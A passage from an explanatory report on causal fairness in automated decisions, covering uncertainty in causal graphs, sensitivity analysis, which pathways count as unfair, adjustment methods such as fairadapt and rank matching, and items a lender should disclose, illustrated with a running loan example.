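| No arrow from the attribute to feature 2 | 0.83 | 18.4% (0 to 59.2%) |

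The 20.5% in the first row is an average, and almost none of the graphs show discrimination near that level. The algorithm collected 327 graphs without background knowledge, and exactly a third as many, 109, once the attribute had to come first. An average of about 58% in a third of the graphs and zero in the rest would give roughly the figure in the table. A deployer who reported only the overall average would hide this difference between the graphs.

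The fourth row is more worrying. Forbidding one arrow reduced the apparent discrimination from more than half of the rejected people to almost none, and produced the narrowest range in the table. The range is narrow because every graph omits that arrow, so it is no evidence of whether the prohibition was correct.

Low entropy doesn't guarantee quality either. On the Adult data, a standard set of US census records, entropy rose from 0.50 to 0.67 when the team added a sensible causal order, because the order ruled out nonsensical arrows that the algorithm had been confident about. The audit had pointed to no discrimination, with high uncertainty, but with the order added it found with high confidence that the classifiers were unfair to women. A similar order gave stable results on COMPAS. Depending on the classifier, between 26.5% and 42.2% of the white defendants predicted not to reoffend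 would have been predicted to reoffend had they been Black. Graph uncertainty therefore doesn't always make an audit useless, since a few uncontroversial facts about which variables come first are sometimes enough.

The causal graph also depends on the choice of discovery algorithm. *Causal Humility* reports the results of three algorithms on the Adult data. PC found a direct arrow from sex to salary and several indirect pathways, including through marital status and working hours. GES produced a much sparser graph that kept the direct arrow from sex but had no pathway from race to salary. FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, could not establish the direction of enough links to confirm any pathway from race, sex or age. The only pathway it confirmed ran from marital status to salary.

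A company that ran only GES could truthfully report that "no race-related causal pathway was identified under this specification". It could not conclude that race has no effect on salary, because the data omit many things, including discrimination and inherited wealth. The comparison doesn't show that the three graphs are equally plausible, and *Causal Humility* doesn't claim that they are. Background knowledge would probably rule out parts of each. But a reader who sees only one graph can't know that another standard algorithm would have produced a different one.

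A wrong graph can also produce a score that is right on average but a wrong explanation. *Privilege Scores* (Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues, 2025) defines a person's privilege score as the prediction they receive in the real world minus the one they would receive in the FiND world, where the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome. The team simulated 50 sets of 1,000 loan applicants in which gender influenced age, using equations that make the men about 49 years old on average and the women about 22. They then estimated the scores using a graph without the arrow from gender to age.

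They compared two adjustment methods, fairadapt and residual-based warping. Both were almost unbiased with the correct graph. With the wrong one, fairadapt's predicted probabilities were off by 3.7 percentage points on average and those of residual-based warping by only 0.1, so the team judged residual-based warping more robust. But it did much worse than fairadapt at breaking the score down into its sources. For one component, a general shift between the two worlds, its 90% confidence intervals contained the true value only 31% of the time, compared with 82% for fairadapt. The wrong graph left out the effect of gender through age. This effect averaged about −0.08, as implied by the published errors, and most of it was assigned to components meant for differences that no listed feature explains. A woman who asked why her score was low could have been given the wrong reasons for a roughly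 correct score. The comparison covered one kind of error in one small simulated graph, so the ranking of the two methods may not hold elsewhere.

Real data raise the same difficulty. In 14,758 mortgage applications from Louisiana, the team found an average privilege score of −0.249 for non-white applicants. The three mediators in the graph (loan amount, debt ratio and purpose of the loan) accounted for only about −0.07 of this. The rest might be direct racial discrimination, or it might flow through mediators missing from the data. With a list of known omissions, the reader at least knows which of these to investigate.

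### Hidden causes and sensitivity analysis

Unmeasured confounding means that two variables in the graph share a cause that nobody recorded. Analysts can't estimate its strength from the data, but they can ask how strong it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. This method, sensitivity analysis, goes back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on whether smoking causes lung cancer. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) extended it to counterfactual fairness in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*.

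They returned to the law school data that Kusner and colleagues had used, with a graph in which race influences earlier grades and entrance-exam scores, and grades also influence exam scores. Something unrecorded, such as private tutoring, might raise both grades and scores. A modeller who overlooks it may credit grades with an influence they don't have and miscalculate what a student would have scored had they been of another race. The analysis runs as follows:

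1. Fit the guessed model, which assumes no hidden causes. Work out the part of each student's grades and scores that the model leaves unexplained, and train a predictor on those parts alone. If the guessed model is true, the predictor is counterfactually fair.
2. Choose a "confounding budget", the strongest correlation that hidden causes might produce between the unexplained parts.
3. Fit a rival model with the same arrows and that correlation built in. Treat it as the truth, and use it to calculate each student's counterfactual grades and scores.
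4. Give the predictor each student's real record and then the counterfactual one. The average squared difference between the two predictions is the counterfactual unfairness.
5. Repeat with other budgets to see how unfairness grows. Alternatively, fix a level of unfairness that would be unacceptable and find the weakest correlation that could produce it.
6. Ask people who know the subject whether hidden causes of that strength are plausible.

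With three or more features, the second step involves many possible patterns of correlation, so an algorithm searches for the worst one within the budget.

In the law school data, unfairness jumped as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that slightly wrong equations caused the first jump and numerical instability the last rise. A survey of National Health Service staff in the UK gave a similar curve. In both datasets, the unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one of which ignored race. This offers only limited reassurance, because they used a different measure for the ordinary predictors, scoring them by how far their predictions were from those of the fair one.

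The lender can do a sensitivity analysis by hand. The applicant needs an adjustment of at least 6 to reach 40, so approving her is correct unless something other than sex accounts for more than 4 of the 10. A labour economist can judge whether that is likely, and the applicant can understand the question. Such a threshold is probably the most useful number a deployer can publish about its graph.

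A sensitivity analysis covers only the errors it was designed for. Kilbertus and colleagues vary the hidden causes but keep the arrows in the graph fixed, while Valério and colleagues vary the arrows and assume that there are no hidden causes. A deployer that has run only one of these analyses has not tested for the errors that the other covers.

Errors in the data also matter. Fawkes and colleagues examined 14 standard fairness datasets, mainly for group measures such as equalised odds. They looked for three problems: recorded outcomes that differ from the real outcome of interest, selection bias, and other policies of the deployer that affect the outcome, as a bank's interest rates affect repayment. Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three. In one test on the Adult data, allowing up to 5% of outcomes to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing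 raised the worst-case violation of equalised odds to its highest possible value. The true violation is rarely as large as the worst case, but an auditor can't rule that out without further assumptions.

Some counterfactual quantities cannot be calculated from the data even when everyone accepts the graph. Suppose a lender approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and nothing confounds sex and approval. An auditor with only these rates wants to know what share of applicants would get a different decision if their sex were different. The share is at least 20%, and it would be 100% if the people the lender would approve as men are exactly those it would refuse as women. If the auditor assumes that being a man never hurts an applicant, the share is exactly 20%.

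Newer methods calculate such ranges for more realistic cases. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) derives bounds for direct effects, indirect effects and spurious effects, which arise from common causes. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, estimate bounds on counterfactual fairness measures and apply them to race, age and sex in COMPAS. A deployer that publishes a range should say which assumptions narrowed it. In the example of the two approval rates, one assumption about men reduced a range of 20% to 100% to a single value, 20%.

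### Methods that need only part of the graph

Other researchers try to do without a complete graph. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) starts from a discovered graph in which some links have no direction. A variable is a definite descendant of the protected attribute if it is downstream in every graph that fits, a definite non-descendant if it is downstream in none, and a possible descendant if it is downstream in some but not others. A cautious modeller predicts only from definite non-descendants. This is fair if the assumptions hold, but it can make predictions less accurate. In simulations with ten variables, the typical error was 1.14, compared with 0.62 for a full model that used every variable. Adding the possible descendants reduced the error to 1.03 but introduced a little unfairness (0.023, compared with 0.288 for the full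 model).

The difficulty disappears if the protected attribute has no causes in the graph. Every variable is then known to be either a descendant of the attribute or not, so the modeller can select the same variables as someone who knows the full graph. Zuo and colleagues think this assumption often holds, since education and salary can't cause a person's sex. It fits disability less well, because smoking can cause disability. Zuo and colleagues also assume no hidden common causes and no selection bias.

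These assumptions would settle the lending case before anyone looked at the evidence. If nothing causes sex, and there are no hidden causes and no selection, any correlation between sex and experience must be an effect of sex. That rules out the advertising explanation. The applicant might welcome this result, but the lender should disclose that it comes from an assumption.

Much can depend on the discovered graph. In real records of 395 students, the algorithm found that sex influenced only study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. The modellers could therefore use every other attribute to predict grades, with almost no loss of accuracy (a typical error of 3.51, compared with 3.49). The resulting unfairness was zero, provided that sex really influences none of the other attributes, which a teacher might well doubt.

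The method in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) requires even less detail, only a graph whose nodes are clusters of variables, such as "medical test results". Inferring this graph from data takes far fewer statistical tests than for a graph of individual variables. Several cluster graphs may still fit the data, so the method identifies the sets of variables that an analyst might need to control for and trains the model to reduce the worst unfairness across them. It assumes that there are no hidden common causes, that the clusters don't influence each other in a cycle, and that independence in the data reflects the graph rather than effects that happen to cancel out.

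The method also targets interventional fairness, which is weaker than counterfactual fairness. Interventional fairness compares the predictions for a whole population when everyone's protected attribute is set to one value with the predictions when it is set to another. A system that would approve half the applicants either way can satisfy it, even if it would approve different people each time, so an individual applicant has no assurance that her own result would be the same. A deployer that uses such a method should name the fairness standard the method meets and publish the clusters, which the user of the method chooses.

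### Items for the disclosure record

No deployer can document the evidence for all 45 pairs of variables in a ten-variable graph. *Causal Humility* sensibly limits disclosure to the assumptions that could materially change the conclusion. It offers no general rule for deciding which rival graphs are plausible enough to include, so the deployer has to make that judgement and should explain it.

1. Graph: the diagram that the system actually uses, with the estimated size of each effect of the protected attribute. The record should also state the important missing arrows in words, for example: "We assume that sex has no effect on work experience."
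2. Source: the people who drew the graph and the studies they relied on, or the discovery algorithm, its settings and the background knowledge supplied to it. If the modellers simplified the graph, they should say what they removed.
3. Evidence for contested arrows: the support for each arrow whose presence, absence or direction could change decisions. If there is none, the entry should read "assumed".
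4. Known omissions: relevant causes that the data lack, how people came to be in the data, and whether each omission is likely to make the adjustment too large or too small.
5. Rival graphs: the alternatives considered, who proposed them, and why the deployer rejected them.
6. Effect on decisions: the number of people whose result changes under each rival graph, and the point at which a typical borderline decision would flip. The lender might write: "If less than 6 of the 10 is an effect of sex, we should not have approved this applicant."
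7. Limits of the checks: which errors the sensitivity analysis covered, and the range of results before the analysts added their more debatable assumptions.

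## What should be disclosed about which influences count as unfair?

Suppose the lender and the applicant agree on every arrow in the causal graph and on the size of every effect. As in the earlier version of the example, women earn 10 less than men, 4 because of lower pay and 6 because of shorter hours. The two can still disagree about the loan. The lender may hold that income is a legitimate ground for refusal wherever it comes from, since people repay out of what they earn. There is then nothing to adjust, so the applicant stays at 34 and the lender refuses her. She may answer that an employer who underpays her shouldn't cost her a loan as well. Each view leads to a different rule:

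| Influences of sex that count as unfair | Her adjusted income | Loan | Lowest income at which a woman gets a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | Refused | 40 |
| Pay | 38 | Refused | 36 |
| Hours | 40 | Approved | 34 |
| Pay and hours | 44 | Approved | 30 |

Even the third row could be defended by someone who thinks employers should correct unequal pay themselves, while society should bear the cost of hours lost to childcare. Wage data can't show which row is right, because the facts are the same in all four. A lender that reports only that it "removed the unfair effects of sex" could be using any of the four.

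### Direct, indirect and pathway-specific effects

A direct effect runs straight from the protected attribute to the decision, and an indirect effect runs through a mediator. Our lender never looks at sex, so the whole effect of sex on its decisions is indirect. Another lender might score applicants by their income and give men 3 extra points. The applicant, who scores 34, would score 37 if her form said "male" and her income stayed the same, so the direct effect is 3. If her income also rose to the 44 she would have earned as a man, she would score 47, so the indirect effect is 10.

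Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, use the standard form of this calculation for averages. Write Y(a, M(a′)) for the outcome when the protected attribute is a but the mediator M keeps the value it would have had under a′. Then

$$E[Y(a)]-E[Y(a')]=\underbrace{E[Y(a,M(a'))]-E[Y(a')]}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{E[Y(a)]-E[Y(a,M(a'))]}_{\text{indirect}}$$

In the example, a is "man" and a′ is "woman", and the total of 13 splits into 3 and 10.

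A pathway-specific effect is narrower because the modeller changes the attribute only along chosen pathways and leaves it as it was along the others. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) bases a standard on this, under which a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had their protected attribute been different along the unfair pathways only. Ordinary counterfactual fairness is the special case in which every pathway is unfair.

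Whether a pathway is unfair depends on the decision. Nabi and Shpitser imagine a construction firm that gives applicants a test of physical strength. Gender influences the results, but the work requires strength, so they regard that pathway as acceptable. An accountancy firm couldn't justify the same test this way, because its work doesn't require strength. Gender may also influence hiring through the number of children an applicant has, and they count that pathway as unfair even in construction, because having children shouldn't harm women's careers.

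A list of acceptable variables may not be precise enough. Loftus and colleagues extend the Berkeley admissions case by adding a source of funding that depends on both the applicant's gender and choice of department. They allow gender to influence funding through the department but not in any other way, so funding reflects both a fair influence and an unfair one. If a university declared only that funding is a legitimate factor, readers could not tell whether it had removed the unfair influence.

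In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) nevertheless label variables, because judging every pathway separately is tedious. They call a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. In our example, a lender that treats income as legitimate has made it a resolving variable. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if any pathway from the protected attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. They also define proxies as variables, such as a person's name, that depend on the attribute and should not affect the prediction.

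These labels come with opposite defaults. On what Kilbertus and colleagues call the sceptical view, every pathway is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable, while on the benevolent view, every pathway is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. The difference matters most for pathways that nobody has examined, which may be the majority in a graph with dozens of variables. A sceptical lender would remove them and a benevolent one would leave them in, even if both had labelled the same few variables identically.

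With no resolving variables, the sceptical standard is a causal counterpart of demographic parity, and with the true outcome as the only resolving variable, it is a counterpart of equalised odds. A deployer that picks either criterion has therefore also taken a position on which causal pathways are unfair, perhaps without noticing. But Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even after people agree on the resolving variables, no criterion based only on observed data can in general determine whether a prediction shows unresolved discrimination, because causal graphs with and without such discrimination can fit the same data.

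### How the same graph gets opposite verdicts

Even with a graph as simple as the Berkeley one, researchers disagree about whether the pathway from gender to admission through choice of department is unfair. Chiappa and Gillam say without qualification that it is not. Kusner and colleagues accept the pathway provided that the choice is under the applicant's control. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) counts it as unfair in the case where social discouragement keeps women out of certain departments.

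Kusner and colleagues' condition is useful because it makes part of the dispute empirical. Interviews or surveys could show how far women avoided some departments because teachers had steered them away, though not how much steering makes a choice no longer one's own.

The usual statistical defence of Berkeley, that women did about as well as men within departments, depends on the same judgement. *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out that such comparisons are appropriate when one assumes that the mediator is legitimate. An auditor who reports "no gap within departments" has made that assumption and should state it next to the figure.

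Researchers also disagree about prior convictions. Nabi and Shpitser analysed the COMPAS records and assumed, for illustration, that it is fair to use prior convictions to predict reoffending even if race influences them, so only the direct effect of race counted as discrimination. In their unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from white to Black along the direct pathway multiplied the odds of predicted reoffending by 1.3. Constraining this figure to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while deleting race reduced it to 64.0%. Bothmann and colleagues use the same records in *What Is Fairness?* but adjust the number of prior convictions as well, because they remove every effect of ethnicity. If the police arrest Black people more readily, a longer record partly reflects policing, and Nabi and Shpitser's constrained model would still pass that difference on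 to its predictions.

The range from 0.95 to 1.05 is itself a value judgement. Nabi and Shpitser describe such limits as the degree of discrimination that "we are willing to tolerate". They also warn against classifying influences by convenience. Hidden common causes can make it impossible to calculate the effect along one pathway. Some researchers had responded by deleting arrows from the graph until the calculation worked, which Nabi and Shpitser call "redefining success". They suggest measuring the hidden causes, calculating a range for the effect, or limiting the effect along a larger set of pathways that includes the unfair one. The last option works only if the effects along those pathways all have the same direction, because opposing effects can cancel out and conceal the unfair one.

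### Removing every effect

Bothmann and colleagues' FiND world removes all pathways, so they do not need to sort them into fair and unfair. They start from Aristotle's principle that one should treat equals equally and unequals unequally. No two people are alike in every respect, so someone has to decide which differences matter. In sentencing a killer, for example, it is irrelevant whether the killer or the victim was richer. In taxation, income matters, and people who earn more usually pay a higher rate. Aristotle calls the relevant quality worthiness, and treatment should depend on it.

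For a loan, worthiness would normally be the probability of repayment. If sex affects that probability and no one has designated sex a protected attribute, Bothmann and colleagues see nothing unfair in treating women and men differently, since they are unequal in the relevant respect. Once sex is protected, worthiness becomes the probability that the person would repay in the FiND world, and people who are equal there should be treated equally. The woman who earns 34 then counts as equal to a man who earns 44, so the lender should give them the same decision.

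They make two arguments for removing indirect effects as well as direct ones. First, they argue that the law requires us to regard two people who differ only in a protected attribute as equal, and that the attribute's consequences for their income or education are part of that difference. Second, removing only some pathways "does not reflect the legal requirements of many current laws", though they accept that the law may change.

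The principle from Aristotle can't support this conclusion alone. A lender that treats income as legitimate can also claim to treat equals equally, as long as "equals" means people who are equally likely to repay in the actual world. Bothmann and colleagues themselves leave it to social negotiation to decide which consequences of an attribute society should bear, and a society might choose to bear only some. Their rule does have the practical advantage that the lender can't declare the most profitable pathway fair.

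### Tying pathways to legal doctrines

In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) connect causal pathways to two doctrines of discrimination law. They link disparate treatment, which concerns the use of the protected attribute in the decision itself, to the direct effect. Disparate impact concerns practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. A business can defend such a practice as a "business necessity" by showing that it is necessary for the job or the service. Plečko and Bareinboim propose splitting a gap between groups by causal mechanism and measuring how much of it comes from mechanisms that business necessity doesn't cover.

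In the lending example, a lender might claim necessity for hours but not for pay, arguing that hours show how much work a borrower can find. The remaining unfair effect would be 4, leaving the applicant at 38 and without a loan. If income as a whole counts as necessary, there is nothing left to adjust. The calculation takes the answer to the legal question as an input, so the lender still has to say who decided that a pathway is necessary and on what evidence.

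This reading of the law conflicts with the one Bothmann and colleagues give, since a necessity defence permits some indirect effects. Nabi and Shpitser quote a US employment ruling that suggests a still narrower reading. The test is whether the employer would have acted in the same way had the employee been of a different race, sex or religion "and everything else had been the same", which they match to the direct effect alone. A deployer that justifies its classification by saying that it "follows discrimination law" therefore explains very little unless it names the rule and says how it interprets it.

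### Whether fairness requires counterfactual fairness at all

In *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, Beigang (2020) argues that a decision can be fair without being counterfactually fair. In Beigang's example, a transport department predicts people's accident rates from their driving ability before issuing licences. A severe visual impairment reduces driving ability, and it is also a disability, which is a protected attribute. The prediction for someone with this impairment would be different if they could see well, so it violates counterfactual fairness, even though it seems fair to consider how well someone drives.

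Beigang draws on the philosopher Eidelson, who holds that discrimination is wrong when it fails to respect someone's standing as a person. It can fail by giving too much weight to a person's group and too little to their own character and choices, as when a landlord rejects a tenant over their religion despite a secure job and good references. Beigang turns this idea into a rule called causal relevance fairness, under which a protected attribute may affect the prediction by no more than it affects the outcome being predicted. If a visual impairment raises someone's real accident rate by 6 percentage points, it may raise the predicted rate by at most 6 points.

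The driving example is convincing, but it doesn't require giving up on pathways. Labelling driving ability as a resolving variable leads to the same verdict and leaves other pathways open to challenge. Beigang's rule is more permissive. If lower pay makes women less likely to repay, the lender may mark them down by the full difference, but no more, however unjust the pay gap is.

Beigang believes that the two standards agree in most striking cases because, for instance, race doesn't cause crime. Beigang's evidence is that racial differences in crime rates disappear once researchers control for socioeconomic factors. But if race affects people's socioeconomic position, those factors are mediators, and controlling for them removes only the indirect effect. Race would then still affect crime under Beigang's definition, which counts all pathways, and the rule would allow predictions to reflect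 that effect. The standard therefore depends on the same contested judgement about mediators that it was meant to make less important.

### Preserving or transforming the status quo

In *Privilege Scores*, Bothmann and colleagues adopt a distinction from Wachter and colleagues (2021) between bias-preserving and bias-transforming methods. A bias-preserving method treats existing society as a neutral starting point and is meant to avoid making it more unequal, typically by balancing a model's error rates across groups. A bias-transforming method treats the starting point as unequal and is meant to correct for that. Equalised odds is bias-preserving because it compares predictions with what people actually did, which past discrimination may have affected. Bothmann and colleagues classify counterfactual fairness as bias-transforming.

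Counterfactual fairness is a transforming method when it removes every effect of the protected attribute. Pathway-specific methods preserve the status quo along each pathway classified as fair. A lender that removes only the direct effect of sex uses the mathematics of a transforming method but still lets the whole pay gap affect its decisions. Readers therefore learn more from the list of pathways than from the name of the method.

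### The Amina example: one decomposition, two readings

*Privilege Scores* contains a fictional case that shows how such a dispute might go. Amina applies for a mortgage. The bank's system gives her a 0.30 probability of repaying, and the bank rejects her. In an approximated FiND world, her probability would be 0.97, so her privilege score is −0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.90 to −0.55. The method divides the score as follows:

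| Source of the difference | Contribution |
|---|---|
| She has no degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) | −0.25 |
| She has no leadership role at work | −0.12 |
| Individual remainder, which neither feature explains | −0.40 |
| General shift between the two worlds | +0.10 |
| Total | −0.67 |

Both sides accept every figure in the table, but the bank can reply that gender affected Amina's score through her career, and that a career is a valid reason for judging someone a higher credit risk. Amina can point to the individual remainder, which is the largest entry and statistically distinguishable from zero. Even if her career is a fair consideration, something else connected with her gender seems to be lowering her score.

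If the bank's view of careers is right, subtracting the two career entries from 0.97 leaves a repayment probability of about 0.60. This is approximate because these contributions depend on the order in which the analyst removes the effects. The example doesn't give the bank's threshold for granting a mortgage. If it were 0.5, Amina would win even on the bank's own classification, but at 0.7 the case would depend entirely on whether careers count as fair.

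Bothmann and colleagues write that the remainder would substantiate Amina's claim of unlawful discrimination. That seems too strong, because they also say that the remainder may reflect mediators missing from the graph. The bank could answer that the missing mediator is her savings, which are also fair to consider. Amina could reply that the bank should have said so before it rejected her. A bank that classifies pathways only after a complaint can find a reason to call the largest one legitimate, so the record should include the date of the classification.

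A similar dispute can arise over real data. Bothmann and colleagues applied the method to records of 22,407 US law students to predict who would pass the bar exam. Black students had an average privilege score of −0.149, of which −0.111 ran through the law school entrance exam and −0.022 through earlier grades. Whether someone calls the entrance exam's portion, about three quarters of the disadvantage, legitimate or unfair depends on whether they regard the exam as a fair measure of ability or think it rewards expensive coaching.

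### When a fairness constraint makes every goal harder to reach

In all the positions described so far, whether a decision is fair depends on what caused it. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, instead examine what happens when an institution adopts causal fairness as a rule. They simulated 100,000 applicants to a college. In their causal graph, race influences educational opportunities, which influence both academic preparation and test scores. The college sees only race and test scores, and has a limited number of places. It wants more of its applicants to graduate and more students admitted from a racial group that has had fewer opportunities.

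For each of several causal definitions of fairness, the team calculated the best policy that satisfied it. In every case, another policy with the same number of places produced both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group. The policies that satisfied the definitions were therefore what economists call strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that every decision-maker who values graduation and gives diversity zero or positive weight would prefer an available alternative.

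Counterfactual fairness produced the most extreme results. The best policy it allowed was a lottery in which every applicant had the same chance of admission, whatever their race or score. A pathway-specific version led to the same lottery, even though it allowed race to influence admission through academic preparation and forbade only the direct pathway from opportunities to test scores, which might reflect coaching or cultural bias in the test.

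The lottery follows from the definition when counterfactuals are uncertain. Suppose the loan applicant earns 34, and being a man would have raised her income by anything from 0 to 20, with every amount equally likely, instead of by exactly 10. As a man, she would have had a 70% chance of earning at least 40. If the lender approves men who earn 40 or more, it must use a lottery that gives women who earn 34 a 70% chance of approval. Each man's chance of approval must likewise equal the average chance of the women he might have been.

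Suppose the applicant with the best chance of approval is a man with a 90% chance. None of the women he might have been has a better chance, yet their average must be 90%, so each of them must have exactly 90%. If he might have had any income as a woman, this covers every woman. Every other man must then have a 90% chance too, because his chance has to match the women's. Only features that the protected attribute doesn't influence can still change an applicant's chance. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, a counterfactually fair policy could admit people by age but not by test score.

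This result does not apply to the original lending example, where being a man adds exactly 10 to everyone's income. A lender that approves men at 40 and women at 30 is therefore counterfactually fair and still selects by income. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge the exception but expect such constant effects to be rare. Their general theorem excludes these cases but covers almost every other distribution of applicants, in a precise mathematical sense, as long as the decision-makers agree on how to rank applicants within each group. The assumption that sex has the same effect on everyone's income also can't be tested with income data, yet it may determine whether a fair lender can use a sensible rule or only a lottery.

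*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) accepts the result and proposes another measure of fairness, on which many undominated policies score perfectly. Silva doesn't discuss the result but draws a distinction that limits its reach. On Silva's account, counterfactual fairness constrains predictions about individuals, while Nilforoshan and colleagues apply it to final decisions. A college could make counterfactually fair predictions of applicants' success and then add other aims, such as a minimum intake from some background. This is a reasonable way to use the method, but the final decisions might no longer be counterfactually fair, and applicants care about decisions. A deployer should therefore say whether its claim of fairness covers predictions or decisions.

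The word "everyone" in the theorem also covers only decision-makers who judge a policy by its results. It excludes someone who thinks that a college wrongs an applicant by letting her race count against her, whatever the graduation figures. But most institutions adopt fairness rules partly to help disadvantaged groups, and they would want to know if a rule led them to admit fewer members of those groups.

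Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest choosing the policy with the best expected results and including diversity among the goals, which also requires a value judgement. In their simulation, admitting a student from the disadvantaged group counts for as much as a 25-point increase in the chance that an admitted student will graduate. People could dispute that figure as fiercely as they dispute whether a pathway is fair, but it is at least a single number that they can see.

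Classifying a pathway as unfair doesn't remove the risk it carries. Silva considers a business owner who faces prejudice from local customers because of their ethnicity. A counterfactually fair prediction may justify the loan, but the business is still more likely to fail, and the owner may end up in debt. Silva suggests spreading the cost of failure, for example through public or charitable funds or tax incentives for banks. A lender could also use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases before ranking the rest by the fair one. If a lender adjusts the woman's income from 34 to 44 but leaves her to repay the loan out of 34, it has decided that she should bear most of the risk, and it should tell her so before she signs.

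### Items for the disclosure record

1. Classification: each pathway from a protected attribute to the decision, including the direct one, marked as fair or unfair. Where pathways share a variable, the record should mark them separately. It should also state how the modeller treated pathways that nobody examined.
2. Reason: why each pathway is fair or unfair, such as the applicant's control over it, its relevance to the task or a named legal rule. If the reason depends on a fact, such as how freely women choose their hours, the record should give the evidence.
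3. Authority: who made the classification, when, whom they consulted and who objected. The record should say if the deployer stands to gain from it.
4. Remaining effect: how much unfair influence the deployer tolerates, and any pathway that it merged with others or left alone because it couldn't calculate the effect.
5. Result of reclassification: how many people in each group would get a different decision if each contested pathway changed sides. The lender might write: "We counted lower pay as unfair and shorter hours as fair. If we had counted both as unfair, we would have approved this applicant."
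6. Effect on goals: what the deployer is trying to achieve, and the expected results with and without the fairness constraint. For a lender, these would include the loans approved and repaid in each group.
7. Cost of failure: who pays if a person approved because of the adjustment cannot repay, and what help is available.

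## What should be disclosed about the adjustment method and the decision rule?

Suppose the lender and the applicant now agree that the whole income gap of 10 is an effect of sex and that all of it is unfair. The lender still has to calculate an adjusted figure for each person and approve or reject each application. Adding 10 to every woman's income works only because the example assumes that sex shifts everyone's income by the same amount. Real data rarely fit that assumption, and developers have devised several procedures to handle this. Each procedure relies on its own assumption about what a person's record would otherwise have looked like, so two lenders with the same graph and the same list of unfair pathways can reach different decisions about the same woman.

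### Predicting from unmeasured factors

Kusner and colleagues' law school predictors used either a hidden trait, "knowledge", or the residuals, the parts of each student's scores that race and sex didn't account for. The hidden-trait method assumes that the trait exists and that the modeller's equations correctly link it to the scores. The residual method assumes that a student's residuals would stay the same if their race or sex were different. On that assumption, a woman who scores 4 points above the average woman would, as a man, have scored 4 points above the average man.

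That can fail when one group's incomes vary more than the other's. Suppose women's incomes are spread evenly between 20 and 40 and men's between 20 and 60, so that the averages are still 30 and 40. The applicant who earns 34 is 4 above the women's average, so the residual method puts her at 44. Matching her rank instead puts her at 48, because she earns more than 70% of women, and a man who earns more than 70% of men earns 48. At a threshold of 45, the lender would refuse her by the first calculation and approve her by the second. Income data can't show which is right, because nobody observes what she would earn as a man.

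The choice also affects people in real data. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, applied both methods to the law school records and found that they ranked 40 randomly chosen Black men in very different orders. The typical error was 0.936 for the hidden-trait method and 0.908 for the residual method, compared with 0.881 for an unconstrained model. The residual method's predictions still differed by race and sex. Silva objects that such results are not evidence about counterfactual fairness if the causal model behind the method is wrong, and doubts that the experiment implemented the original methods properly. Even so, a student would want to know which method a law school had used.

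### Matching ranks in a reference group

Another approach is to move each person to the same rank in a reference group, the group whose distribution serves as the standard. Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, present a method of this kind, fairadapt, with a loan example in which gender influences education and salary, and education influences salary. A woman who is better educated than 60% of women receives, in the adjusted data, the education level that exceeds 60% of men's. The method then ranks her salary among women with her actual education, and gives her the salary that has the same rank among men with her adjusted education. In symbols, a woman's education *x* becomes the value *x̃* for which

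$$\Pr[X \ge \tilde{x} \mid \text{man}] = \Pr[X \ge x \mid \text{woman}]$$

The modeller can exempt any variable that people accept as a fair influence.

Plečko and Meinshausen assume that people would keep their rank if their protected attribute were different, and they acknowledge that nobody can test this, even in principle. The rival income model described earlier, in which whatever raises a woman's income would have lowered a man's, violates this assumption. If the assumption is false, the adjusted data still look the same for both groups, so the method treats the groups alike, but the lender can no longer guarantee fairness to each applicant.

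Plečko and Meinshausen defend the assumption by pointing out that matching ranks distorts the data as little as possible and keeps people in their original order. They add that it would be hard to call it fair if a very successful woman lost her high rank in the imagined world. This last argument is about what she deserves, and is not evidence of what she would have earned. A lender could reasonably adopt rank matching on those grounds, but should then present it as a value judgement rather than a finding.

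Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023), in *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, also match ranks, but to approximate the FiND world, in which the applicant remains a woman. With invented figures, and with age as a confounder, the adjustment of our applicant's income would run as follows:

1. Fit one model that predicts women's incomes from their age and another that does the same for men. For people of her age, the models predict 31 and 39.
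2. Subtract the women's prediction from her actual income: 34 − 31 = 3.
3. Rank this difference among those of all the women. Hers is larger than 70% of them.
4. Find the difference that has the same rank among the men, say 5.
5. Add it to the men's prediction: 39 + 5 = 44.

The modeller repeats this for every other variable downstream of sex, including past repayment, and trains the final model on the adjusted records. The third step pools women of all ages, which works best if the spread of incomes around the prediction is about the same at every age. The final model doesn't use sex, but the lender must still know each new applicant's sex to adjust their record before the model scores it. The lender therefore needs a rule for applicants who decline to state their sex. If it treats them as men by default, our applicant will be refused the loan if she doesn't state hers.

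Yes/no variables cause another problem, because everyone with the same answer has the same rank. Fairadapt resolves this with a random draw. If 60% of women and 45% of men have no degree, it randomly picks a quarter of the women without a degree and gives them one in the adjusted data. Two women with identical records can then get different decisions by chance, and a woman who applies again might get a different decision. Bothmann and colleagues avoid the draw by calculating a score for each person and applying a cut-off.

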